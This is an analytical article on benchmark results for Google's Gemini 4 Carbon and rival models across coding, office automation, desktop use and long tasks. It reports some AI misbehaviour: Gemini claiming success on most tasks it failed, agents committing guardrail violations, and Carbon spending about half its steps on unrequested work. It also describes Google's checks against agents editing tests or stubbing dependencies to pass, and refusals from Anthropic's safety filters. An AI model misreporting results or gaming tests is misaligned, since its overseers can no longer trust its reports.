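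A task still scores zero if the model fails any one blocker, so tasks become harder to pass as the number of blockers grows. Suppose a task has ten blockers and a model has a 95% chance of clearing each one, independently of the others. It clears all ten with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. With 14 blockers, roughly the increase Cognition made, the probability falls to 49%. For a weaker model with a 90% chance on each blocker, it falls from 35% to 23%. The stronger model loses about a fifth of its successes and the weaker one about a third. This is only a sketch, because real blockers aren't independent and the tasks also grew, but Cognition's results follow the same pattern.

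| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |

Google's Argon was seven points behind Opus 5.5 on version 1.1. The gap grew to 19 points on version 2.0, whose harder tasks and stricter grading revealed a weakness that the older version had mostly hidden.

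Artificial Analysis, which has its own implementation of version 2.0 with the same 132 tasks, says a solution that clears every blocker scores between 70% and 100%. If Cognition's scores work the same way, Opus's 45.5% means that between 45.5% and 65% of its solutions cleared every blocker. For Argon, the range is 26% to 38%.

The standard may also have become stricter than the one real projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Some of those differences are clearly justified. In one case, an automated review found a security hole in the project's own code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. But a model can fail a FrontierCode task with a change that a busy maintainer would have accepted.

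Cognition's comparison has no row for Carbon. Artificial Analysis must have run Carbon on FrontierCode 2.0, because that benchmark is part of version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, but the coding scores it reported for Carbon in October were for FrontierCode 1.1. Argon's score fell from 47.5% to 26.3%, but that doesn't mean Carbon's would fall by the same amount, even though Google built Carbon on Argon.

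Carbon's 51% on version 1.1 also gives little indication of how it would score on version 2.0. The models with the nearest scores in Cognition's table, SWE-2 (50.0%) and GPT-6 Astra (53.3%), fell to 23.9% and 42.8% on version 2.0. Carbon could plausibly land near either figure, and the difference matters a good deal to anyone who wants to merge its work without much review. Google says Carbon spends extra tokens on checking its own changes, a habit that thoroughness criteria reward, so there is reason to hope for a score near the higher figure. However, Carbon came close on most Android Bench tasks but finished relatively few, which is a reason for doubt.

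In November, Artificial Analysis updated two benchmarks in its Coding Agent Index. It replaced FrontierCode 1.1 with version 2.0, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 4.1, which has the same tasks but corrected tests. Carbon's score of 59 is from the October version of the index, so it is not comparable with scores on the new one. Carbon's rank could also change, because a third of the index now depends on the benchmark where Argon lost almost half its score.

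## Agentic work in business and desktop software

Much office work involves little or no programming. After the online shop has stopped charging tax twice, someone still has to find the customers who overpaid, then refund and email them. An agent could send requests directly to the shop's payment and email software through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program accepts from another. One request would return the affected orders as text, and the next would refund a specified amount on one of them.

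The agent could also work through the screen, as a person does. This is called computer use. In Google's version, described in Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*, the model receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as a mouse click or typing, which the customer's own code carries out. Computer use works with almost any software a person can use, including old programs that have no API. However, Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, argue that it needs much more computing power than APIs do, and that APIs are more practical for high-volume business automation in the near term. Both work at Zapier, which makes its money by connecting web applications, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

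Google's October table covers both kinds of work. Google DeepMind files the last two rows below under computer use.

| Test | Carbon | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 53.9% | 51.3% | 41.4% | 42.5% |
| OSWorld-2.1, offline subset | 81.5% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 87.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 77.4% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 71.6% |

### AutomationBench

Each AutomationBench task creates a small simulated company with its own emails, calendars, spreadsheets and customer records. The benchmark imitates 47 real applications, which accept about 500 commands in total. The agent finds commands with a tool that searches the applications' documentation by keyword and returns the five best matches, because it isn't given a list. A second tool sends requests to the applications. The agent receives a single instruction, can't ask questions, and has at most 50 steps.

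In a sample task on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent is told that the company has closed the "Meridian Corp Platform Deal" and has to mark the deal as won and notify the right team. Three deals have nearly identical names, and the right one is worth €120,000. A spreadsheet contains two exchange rates, and the newer one (1.30) makes the deal worth $156,000. Another spreadsheet lists the customer as mid-market in December and as an enterprise in January. The rule for choosing the team is in an email, not in the instruction. Enterprise deals go to the executive team, and also to the support team if the customer has a serious open complaint. This customer has one, filed under its parent company.

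The grader inspects the simulated company's data and ignores the agent's final message. In the Meridian task, it checks that the right deal is marked as won, that each of two teams has an email with the correct details, and that three other teams, which a careless agent might have chosen, have not received one. The last three checks also prevent an agent from passing by emailing everybody. A task counts only if every check passes, so an agent that used the older exchange rate would announce a deal of $132,000 and score zero, even if it did everything else correctly.

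To test whether the tasks were solvable, Shepard and Salimans gave models a hint sheet that said which commands to use, but not what values to put in them. Even small models such as Anthropic's Haiku then scored around 80–100%. Without hints, Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5%. The difficulty evidently lies in finding the right command and the right record, since a small model can do the rest.

#### Carbon's lead in October

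Carbon scored 53.9%, 11.4 points ahead of Opus 5.5, the highest-scoring model from another company in Google's table. The scores probably all come from Zapier's own runs, since Google labels the row "Zapier" and the 31.4% it lists for Claude Fable 5.1 matches Zapier's leaderboard.

Carbon's lead over Opus is too large to be due to chance. Zapier's private test set has 657 tasks, so the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and Carbon's lead is four times that. Argon, the model Carbon was built on, also leads Opus, by 8.8 points. Carbon's 2.6-point lead over Argon is within one standard error, so the test doesn't show that Carbon is better than Argon at this work.

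Refusals complicate the comparison with Anthropic. An older model, Opus 5, had to help with about 40% of tasks because Fable 5.1's safety filter blocked steps in them. Zapier also reran the tasks that Opus 5.5 refused, letting Anthropic's fallback models take over. If Google copied the 42.5% for Opus 5.5 before that rerun, part of Carbon's lead came from refusals, and it would be smaller now.

Google's models were already strong in this area before Gemini 4. In April, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6%, nearly level with the leader, Claude Opus 4.7, at 9.9%. The same Gemini model was far behind on coding.

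#### Whether Carbon still leads

Franzen reported on 10 November, a day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, that Carbon still led Zapier's benchmark. By early December Google's newer model, Neon, led or shared the lead in four of Zapier's six business areas.

| Area | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon, 59.0% | Gemini 4 Argon, 58.1% |
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon, 68.0% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 64.0% |
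| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon, 68.0% | – |
| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon, 46.0% | Gemini 4 Argon, 45.0% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon, 65.0% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 60.0% |
| Human resources | GPT-6.2 Astra, 43.3% | Gemini 4 Argon, 39.2% |

Several of these gaps are tiny. Each area has a little over 100 tasks, so Carbon leads in support by about one task. Zapier also uses the effort level at which each model scored best in each area, which favors models tested at many levels. The table is still good evidence that Google's models as a group are ahead of the competition, since they take eleven of the twelve places.

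Carbon has also lost first place on *AutomationBench-AA*, the version run by Artificial Analysis, where it led in October. Neon now leads with 79.3%, ahead of Carbon with 77.8%. These scores are much higher than Zapier's because Artificial Analysis gives partial credit. It counts the share of each task's objectives that the agent completed without a "guardrail violation", which seems to mean one of the forbidden outcomes, such as emailing the wrong team.

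Ignoring violations, Carbon completed 94% of objectives, the highest share of any model. The drop from 94% to 77.8% therefore comes from things Carbon did that it should not have done. If a violation cancels all the credit for a task, and violations are spread evenly, about one task in six contained one. Neon completed no more objectives than Carbon, so it presumably came first by committing fewer violations. (The models with the fewest violations of all are small, weak ones, which probably do too little to break anything.)

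A model can complete 94% of objectives and still fail almost half of Zapier's tasks, because missing one objective fails the whole task. Extra blockers lower FrontierCode scores for the same reason. With five objectives per task and an independent 94% chance of completing each, the model completes all five 73% of the time. Losing a sixth of those successes to violations lowers the rate to 61%, not far above the 53.9% Zapier measured.

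Failures matter more to a business if nobody notices them. Shepard and Salimans examined the April results and found that Gemini had reported success in 91% of the tasks it failed, compared with 72% for Opus. Carbon may report its failures more reliably than its predecessor, but a company would be taking a risk if it relied on Carbon's closing message to judge whether a task had succeeded.

### OSWorld

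Google's OSWorld result comes from OSWorld-2.1, a recent release of a benchmark whose tasks are much longer than those in the original OSWorld. XLANG Lab, the research group that developed it, describes version 2.0 in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). That version has 108 tasks, which an agent carries out on a real desktop with ordinary programs and 31 imitation websites, including an email service and a bank.

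In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It has to follow a PDF guide to an old-fashioned claims website, find the right amount among messy receipts, match the purchase to email and bank records, and get the employee's details from an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. The documents also contradict each other on one point, which the agent is supposed to ask the user about. A simulated user answers, using only facts that the task's author has supplied.

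The grader then checks the final state of the computer against a list of checkpoints, with an average of 27 per task. The strict score is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed.

#### What "offline" means

Google's table doesn't define "offline", but it most likely refers to tasks that an agent can finish without the live internet, using only the desktop programs and the imitation websites. Carbon itself still runs on Google's servers. Steel.dev, which collects published scores for AI agents, warns against comparing scores on the offline subset with scores that cover both online and offline tasks.

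Google's figures are almost certainly partial scores. Steel.dev lists Argon's earlier result on the offline subset, 69.2% on the August release, as a partial score and as the best of three runs. If Google tested Carbon in the same way, 81.5% means that Carbon passed about four-fifths of the checkpoints in an average task, not that it finished four-fifths of the tasks. The figure would also slightly overstate Carbon's typical performance, because it would come from the best of three runs. Anthropic reported a partial score of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 on a modified version of the August release, but a strict score of 41.7%. Carbon could plausibly have failed at least one checkpoint in half of its tasks.

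#### How far Carbon trails

Opus 5.5 scored 5.7 points higher than Carbon, and GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as Carbon. Because there were only about 100 tasks, the gap between Opus and Carbon has a standard error of up to five points. Opus was probably better at these tasks, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

On Agents' Last Exam, the other computer-use test in Google's table, Carbon led GPT-6 Astra by 4.3 points and Opus 5.5 by 5.8. The table therefore doesn't show that Carbon is behind in computer use generally.

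### AA-Briefcase

AutomationBench and OSWorld mostly test whether the agent leaves the right data in the right place. Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase to test another part of office work, producing documents that other people have to read and rely on.

AA-Briefcase has 91 private tasks in four projects, each covering several weeks of a simulated job in a field such as data science or corporate strategy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), experts from companies including Google and McKinsey helped write the tasks. The agent might have to produce a financial model or a board presentation. For each task, it works from hundreds of files, including emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts that sometimes contradict each other.

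The grade has three parts. The first is a rubric of pass-or-fail checks on whether the agent followed the instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. The other two compare the document with one that another model produced for the same task, one on the quality of the analysis and the other on how professional the document looks.

#### The Elo scale

Artificial Analysis combines the three parts into an Elo rating. Elo ratings come from chess, where they predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a model is *d* points ahead of another, its expected share of wins is

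1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Artificial Analysis gave Carbon a rating of 1609 in October and Argon 1483, a difference of 126 points. Since 10^(−126/400) is about 0.48, Carbon should produce the better document in 1/1.48, or about 67%, of comparisons with Argon, compared with 50% if their ratings were equal.

| Model | AA-Briefcase Elo, October | Carbon's expected win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1678 | 40% |
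| Muse Wonder (max) | 1659 | 43% |
| Grok 4.7 (xhigh) | 1638 | 46% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1609 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1483 | 67% |

The win rates are an interpretation, because the Elo rating includes rubric scores, which don't come from comparing models. They are still a reasonable guide to the size of the gaps. An Elo rating doesn't measure how good the work is in absolute terms. When the benchmark came out in June, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, passed every rubric check on only 3% of tasks.

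#### What improved

Carbon gained most in presentation, where it scored 1598, 293 points above Argon. In analytical quality it scored 1671, 120 points above Argon. Both ratings come from direct comparisons, so the formula applies to them more literally. It predicts that Carbon's document will look more professional than Argon's about 84% of the time and have the better analysis about 67% of the time.

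It is less clear that Carbon got more of the content right. The overall rating rose by 126 points, while two of its three parts rose by 293 and 120. If the overall rating weights the three parts equally, the rubric part fell by about 35 points. Artificial Analysis may weight them differently, but unless presentation counts for almost nothing, the rubric part either rose by less than the overall rating or fell.

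Artificial Analysis's June results suggest a possible reason for the gain in presentation. The models that produced the best-looking documents were those that most often viewed their own work as an image before submitting it. Claude Fable 5 did so about 21 times per task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about once in ten tasks. If Carbon's extra checking includes looking at finished pages, that would explain much of the improvement, but the firm hasn't said whether it does.

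#### Carbon's position in December

Claude models are much further ahead of Carbon than the three rivals in the October comparison were. On 3 December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with a rating of 1811, followed by Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Fable 5.2 with 1781. Google's highest-rated model was Neon, with 1697. Carbon was not in the top 15, in which the lowest rating was 1653. If Carbon's rating is still close to 1609, Opus 5.5 should beat it about three times in four.

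Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 both came out in September, so they were probably well ahead of Carbon when Google announced it. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that published ratings move a little after release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, went from 1678 to 1672. Changes that small don't affect the comparison with Claude.

### Why Carbon leads on some of this work and trails on the rest

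The testers haven't explained Carbon's uneven results, but the designs of the tests suggest some reasons. AutomationBench mostly requires an agent to find exact facts in a large amount of text and apply a written rule to them, much like GraphWalks, the long-input test on which Carbon had its widest lead. AutomationBench also suits a model that uses extra tokens to check its work, because an agent can confirm an exchange rate or a customer's name with one more request.

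An agent needs the same skills to find evidence for an AA-Briefcase task, but it must also turn that evidence into a document that a grader prefers to a competitor's. Carbon's rating was lower for presentation than for analysis, though the two scales may not be comparable. Google's earlier models had a similar weakness. In June, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse on AA-Briefcase than their general ability would suggest, and that Flash spent much of its effort running scripts and calculations.

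Weak visual understanding doesn't explain Carbon's OSWorld result very well, even though the agent works from screenshots. Carbon beat Opus 5.5 on both tests of visual understanding in Google's table, one of them on charts, and on Agents' Last Exam. XLANG Lab also found that the agents it tested in June seldom failed because they couldn't operate the screen. More often, they forgot a constraint, missed a message that arrived while they were working, or guessed when they should have asked the user.

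On AutomationBench, the simulated company changes only when the agent changes it, and there is no user to ask, so an agent can't fail by missing a new message or by not asking a question. Carbon may be better at searching a fixed set of records than at keeping up with a changing one, but this is a guess, and testing it would require task-by-task results from OSWorld.

Two models with similar scores on the same benchmark can solve largely different tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were almost tied on AutomationBench in April, Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved, and Opus failed 70% of the tasks that Gemini solved.

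## Long-horizon work: how long a task Carbon can carry through

Google said in October that its teams had seen Carbon "run for days," which describes how long the agent itself worked. Someone deciding what to hand over to an agent usually wants to know how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. Those two numbers can be very different, and step or token counts may not match either one.

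### Four measures of length

| Measure | What it counts | What changes it when the task stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled-human time | Hours a competent person would need | How well that person knows the code |
| Dependent steps | Actions that build on the results of earlier actions | How much the agent does in each step |
| Tokens | All the text the agent reads and writes | How often it rereads files, and how much it reasons |
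| Running time | Hours between start and finish | Server speed, and how many agents work at once |

The time a skilled human would need is the best of these measures for comparing tasks, because the others depend more on how the agent works.

A programmer who knows the code might fix the online shop's sales tax bug in half an hour, so in skilled-human time it is a half-hour task, however long an agent takes. One agent finds the faulty discount routine, changes three lines, repairs the refunds and stops after five minutes. A more cautious agent reads every routine that touches a price, considers currencies the shop doesn't accept, and reruns all the tests after each small edit. It could easily run for three hours and use fifty times as many tokens to produce much the same repair.

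Kernel, which benchmarks models on private coding tasks, reported a similar result in *Why is Gemini 4 Carbon taking so long?* (2026). A set of bug fixes that routinely took Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra a few minutes took Carbon close to an hour. Carbon went through about seven times as many steps as Astra, wrote seven times as much text and processed more than sixteen times as much input. Slower servers explained only 16–30% of its extra time compared with Astra, and the rest came from this extra work.

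Input grows faster than the number of steps because an agent normally sends the model the whole record of the task again at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens to the record, the model processes about *kn*²/2 tokens over *n* steps, so seven times as many steps would mean 49 times as much input. Kernel's lower ratio is expected because part of the record, such as the instructions, stays the same length. Still, a token count can make a run look much longer than a step count does.

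An agent's running time can also be shorter than the time a person would need. A task in OSWorld 2.0, the desktop benchmark from XLANG Lab, takes a person about 1.6 hours and an agent about 318 tool calls (requests to a program, such as a click or a command). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations in which Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, needed roughly 75 and scored lower. Google's "days" could therefore describe a job that would take an engineer weeks or an afternoon.

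### How errors add up

The number of steps in a task matters because an agent can go wrong at each one. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any error ruins the task. It then completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. An average OSWorld 2.0 task takes 318 tool calls, so small differences in *p* have large effects on the chance of success.

| Reliability per step | Chance of no error in 318 steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
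|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 20% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 73% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 97% | 6,931 |

The last column is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks with ten times as many steps. This improvement is hard to see on short tests. On a ten-step task, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of success only from 90% to 99%.

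Real errors aren't independent, though, as Anthropic's OSWorld results for Claude Fable 5.1 show. The model passed 77.9% of the checkpoints in an average task, and a task has about 27 of them. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed all 27 in about one task in a thousand (0.779²⁷). It did so in 41.7% of tasks, and in the rest it passed about 62% of checkpoints on average. One wrong decision, such as picking the wrong receipt for an expense claim, can make the model fail several checkpoints, while a task without such a decision may go perfectly. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many long tasks an agent will finish.

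#### Checking and repair

The formula also assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. In the online shop, the agent's first change broke refunds, but a test failed and the agent revised the change, so the finished code did not contain the mistake.

If an agent errs on a share *e* of its steps, and catches and repairs a share *c* of those errors, only *e*(1 − *c*) of its steps leave lasting damage. Its chance of success over *n* steps becomes

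(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

An agent that errs on 1% of steps has a 4% chance of completing a 318-step task if it repairs none of its errors. Repairing half of them raises that chance to 20%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 73%, the same as for an agent that errs on only 0.1% of steps and repairs none.

Checking adds steps, and the agent can make mistakes in those too. If checking doubled the task to 636 equally error-prone steps, the 73% would fall to 53%, which is still far better than 4%.

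A more serious limit is that the agent can fix only the errors its checks reveal. The shop's tests caught the refund problem because somebody had written a refund test. If nobody has written one for gift cards, rerunning the tests won't show the agent that gift cards are still taxed twice. Rereading its own work may not help either, since a model that misunderstood the complaint will probably misunderstand it again. The agent may also make errors it can't undo, such as sending an email to the wrong team.

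### What Carbon does with its extra tokens

Kavukcuoglu said in November that Carbon uses more tokens than Argon on exploration, reasoning and verification, which fits this picture well. Exploration lowers the risk that the agent bases its plan on a misunderstanding of the code, for example because it overlooked a second routine that computes tax. More reasoning should reduce the error rate *e*, and more verification should raise the share *c* of errors that the agent repairs. Both would help most on long tasks.

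Google didn't report how much each of these contributes. Kernel's traces give some idea of Carbon's extra work on bug fixes. Kernel labeled every step of the Astra and Carbon runs by its purpose and found that about half of Carbon's steps went into work not requested in the bug report. After finding the cause, Carbon examined every related path through the code. It also protected the code against cases that the facts in the bug report had already ruled out. Of the lines of code it read, 39% were lines it had read before, compared with 7% for Astra.

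In one sample run, Astra identified the cause within a minute and had written its fix three minutes later. Carbon identified the cause after about six minutes, then spent another 25 before it wrote any code. Kernel considered whether Carbon was unsure that it had found the cause or had a general habit of carrying on. To tell which, Kernel repeated a run in a modified harness that asked Carbon every five turns whether it already knew enough to make the fix. The delay before the first edit fell from 25 minutes to about 10, and the whole run from 37 minutes to 28.

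Kernel concludes that the cause is mostly habit, perhaps from training that rewards correct answers more than it penalizes extra steps. This is plausible, but the experiment covers a single bug, and repeated runs can differ by several minutes by chance. The question may also have made Carbon more confident, which would support the other explanation.

Lowering the effort didn't solve the problem, because Carbon then often failed to produce any fix and kept rereading the same code. Some of the tokens it uses at high effort must therefore be useful.

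Whether the rest are wasted depends on the task. Kernel's bug reports contained facts that ruled out the cases Carbon checked for. On FrontierCode 2.0, where some requirements are unstated, an agent that examines related paths is more likely to find the gift cards. Task length also matters. Twenty-five minutes of checking takes up most of the time spent on a small bug fix, but it is a small precaution at the start of a job that could run for two days on a false assumption. Carbon's way of working should therefore suit long tasks better than the ones Kernel gave it. Rereading files is harder to justify, however long the task, because it gives an agent little new information unless something has changed.

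### Teams of agents in Antigravity

Alongside Carbon, Google released a second aid for long tasks, a preview of the Antigravity command `/swarm`. According to Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, the command starts several named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. paddo describes it as one coordinator with many parallel workers.

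Suppose the online shop is switching to a new tax service. The coordinator might give the checkout to one agent, refunds to another and invoices to a third. If the checkout agent starts storing the tax rate as 0.2 instead of 20, it has to post that on the message board. Otherwise the refund agent will use a rate a hundred times too small, even though each agent's own tests pass. A verifier that runs an order through the whole shop, from purchase to refund, would catch the mismatch.

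Dividing the work shortens the running time but doesn't by itself make success more likely. If six agents take 53 steps each at 99% reliability, each has a 59% chance of making no error. The chance that all six succeed is 0.59⁶, or about 4%, the same as for one agent that takes 318 steps. A team can still do better than a single agent, because each worker has a shorter record to keep track of and the verifier may notice a mistake that the worker who made it would overlook. But a team can also make errors that a single agent can't, such as the mismatched tax rates.

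Parallel work also makes running time harder to interpret. paddo ran four separate Carbon sessions at once and fitted 8.3 hours of agent time into about two hours. Google hasn't said whether its multi-day runs used one agent or a team, or whether it added up the hours of agents working in parallel.

#### Checks that the agents can't change

On 13 November, Google Research announced a related command, `/teamwork`, which KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026) describes in detail. Several agents try different solutions in parallel, and automatic checkers, which Google calls falsifiers, determine which solutions work. A falsifier can be a set of tests, a simulator, a mathematical proof checker, or a hardware counter that measures speed. Each agent gets only the files and tools it needs for its part, which is meant to keep it from losing track of its work on tasks that last several days.

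Rewrite, one of the patterns in `/teamwork`, handles large migrations, such as moving a program to another language. An agent may start on a module only when the modules it depends on compile, and the finished module must pass the original, unchanged tests. Google chose these rules to prevent agents from replacing a difficult dependency with a placeholder or editing a test until it passes. With either shortcut, the loop would report success while the error remained.

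Both of KIberblick's examples, one of which involves the operating-system kernel Zircon, used Argon. They are evidence that a good harness can carry a model through a large project, but they are not evidence about Carbon.

Experience elsewhere also suggests that the harness accounts for a good deal of an agent's performance. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares an old and a new swarm at Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Both swarms built the database program SQLite from scratch, and the better-coordinated one reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Cursor sells agents, so it has an interest in this result, but the result is a reason not to credit the model with everything a swarm achieves.

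Separating the two contributions for Carbon would require running Carbon and Argon on the same long tasks, each alone and in `/swarm`, with equal token budgets. Google doesn't appear to have published such a comparison. For now, the best evidence on the model itself comes from benchmarks that give every model the same simple harness.

### FrontierSWE 2

FrontierSWE 2 is the most direct test of Google's claim. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists 34 tasks in programming, performance, scientific computing, visual reasoning and AI research. In one, the agent has to rewrite git, the standard program for tracking code changes, in the programming language Zig. In others, it has to decode speech from recordings of brain activity or train a weather-forecasting model.

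An agent can work on each task for up to 20 hours and receives a score between 0 and 100%. Every model attempts every task five times, at its maximum reasoning effort, in a minimal harness called proximus. The main score is the average over all attempts and tasks. The 20-hour limit applies to the agent's running time, and the tasks would take a person much longer. Rewriting git, for example, would probably take a programmer weeks.

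Progress on this kind of work has been fast. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that agents averaged 11 hours per task on the original version of FrontierSWE and failed almost all of the tasks. The leading scores on version 2 are above 60%, but the two results aren't comparable, because a model could score 60% on version 2 by getting a little over halfway on every task without finishing any.

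Aleinikov reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5% and Carbon 61.2% in Google's October table. Whether this 4.3-point gap is meaningful depends on how much the difference between the two models' scores varies across the 34 tasks. The standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √34 (about 5.8), so the gap is more than twice its standard error only if the standard deviation is below about 12.5 points. The standard deviation is probably higher than that for two strong models on open-ended projects, so Carbon may be just as good as Astra at this work, but the result doesn't support the idea that it is better.

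Carbon was not yet public in October, so either Google ran the test itself or the benchmark's makers had early access. If the run followed the leaderboard's rules, Carbon worked without Antigravity or a team of agents. Its score would then mostly reflect the model's own ability, not what a customer could achieve with `/swarm`.

### DeepSWE

The other long software benchmark Google has used for its models is DeepSWE, on which earlier Gemini models improved greatly during 2026. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Datacurve, which made the benchmark, wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for the changes in SWE-Bench Pro.

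Datacurve also wrote the graders by hand, and they check what the program does rather than how the agent wrote it. In Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, that benchmark's graders accepted wrong solutions at a rate of 8% and rejected correct ones at a rate of 25%. Rejecting correct solutions is especially unfair on long tasks, which usually have more than one good solution.

All current models on the DeepSWE leaderboard run in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, without internet access. Each model attempts the full set four times, and its score is the share of attempts that pass. An attempt fails if it overflows the context window or runs out of time. The time limit could lower Carbon's score, since it works slowly.

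Carbon appears to have no public DeepSWE score. The harness would not prevent one, since Kernel ran Carbon in mini-SWE-agent and saw no meaningful difference from its usual results. A score would be valuable because DeepSWE, with 113 tasks, can separate close competitors better than FrontierSWE 2.

### Is Carbon "state-of-the-art" on long tasks?

If the phrase Kavukcuoglu used in October means that no other model was better, it is inconsistent with Google's own table, in which another model scored higher than Carbon on FrontierSWE 2. The gap is small enough that they may be tied, but even then Carbon would not be the leader.

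Google could cite Carbon's first places on Terminal-Bench-Science, AutomationBench and long-input tests in its defense, but the last two don't show whether a model can stay on track through a project lasting days. AutomationBench stops an agent after 50 steps, and answering a question about a long input requires no chain of actions.

FrontierSWE 2 supports the phrase if it means only that Carbon was among the best models available. Google's wording for developers two weeks later, "frontier performance", describes the evidence more accurately.

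### Desktop work and simulated businesses

OSWorld 2.0 would be a good complement to the software tests, since its 108 tasks come with an estimate of how long they take a person. Google hasn't reported a Carbon score on version 2.0, only on the offline subset of version 2.1.

OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, while Google's table gives it 80.9% on the offline subset of OSWorld 2.1. Carbon and Astra were almost level on that subset, so a reasonable guess for Carbon on version 2.0 is a score in the low seventies. Both of Astra's scores probably include partial credit, so even with a version 2.0 score for Carbon, we still wouldn't know how many of the tasks, which take a person 1.6 hours each, it could complete without a mistake.

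Simulated businesses test a different aspect of long tasks, which is whether an agent can keep acting sensibly for thousands of steps. In Vending-Bench, for example, an agent runs a vending-machine business over many simulated days, ordering stock and setting prices, and its score depends on how much money it has at the end. Each decision is easy, but the agent has to remember which orders are on their way and recover from a bad week. Carbon doesn't appear to have a published result on Vending-Bench, so there is no evidence on whether its careful checking of code carries over to running a business.

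### METR's time horizon

METR measures length in skilled-human time. It gives people with the relevant skills a set of tasks and records how long they take, then has a model attempt the same tasks. Success usually becomes less common as the human time increases. In METR's original method, a curve fitted to the results gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours:

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

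Here *b* describes how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the time horizon. At *t* = *h*, the formula gives 50%, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months, growing roughly tenfold a year.

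A model with a 27-hour horizon would fail half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, so a company can't rely on it for tasks of that length. If *b* is 1, it would complete 80% of tasks that take a person just under seven hours and 90% of those that take three. The figure also applies to tasks that are mostly software and have answers a program can check. An agent that tests and repairs its work has an advantage on such tasks, and will probably do worse where it has no reliable way to find its errors.

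Neither METR nor Google appears to have published a time horizon for Carbon. Its results on FrontierSWE 2 and Terminal-Bench suggest that it isn't far behind the best models. If it trailed the leader by one doubling, or about 3.6 months of progress, its horizon would be 13 or 14 hours. That is a guess based on the general pace of progress, and METR could easily measure a horizon well above or below it.

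Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, though Argon was automating some components of that work with people still involved. A model that could reliably carry out research projects lasting several days would probably have had a larger effect, so Argon most likely couldn't do this in October. The report can't show how much Carbon has improved since then.

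## The context window: 1 million or 4 million tokens

An agent that works for days produces a very long record, so a large context window would help with the tasks Google had in mind. On 28 October the Greek technology site techgear.gr reported that Carbon's window was 4 million tokens. Artificial Analysis listed 1 million on the same day. Google's announcement gave no specification for developers, as Franzen noted, so readers couldn't yet use it to check either figure.

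### Google's limits

Google has since published the specification, and 1 million is the right figure. Digital Matters' *Gemini 4 Carbon Is Generally Available* (2026) draws on Google's developer guide, which gives a window of 1,048,576 tokens (2²⁰) shared by input, thinking and output. ngrok, which routes its customers' requests to Carbon, gives the same number in *Gemini 4 Carbon is in AI Gateway* (2026).

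On 1 October techgear.gr had also given Argon a window of 4 million tokens, which was also wrong. When Google opened Argon to developers two weeks later, *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026) reported a shared window of 1,048,576 tokens. Real Python's *Gemini 4 Carbon Explained* says Carbon has the same window as Argon. A million tokens is also normal for Google. AI Toolbox, which sells an add-on for Gemini, lists about that many for every current Gemini model in the API.

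Google is unlikely to have given its first testers a larger window than it later gave the public, because Artificial Analysis recorded 1 million tokens while Carbon was still in limited release.

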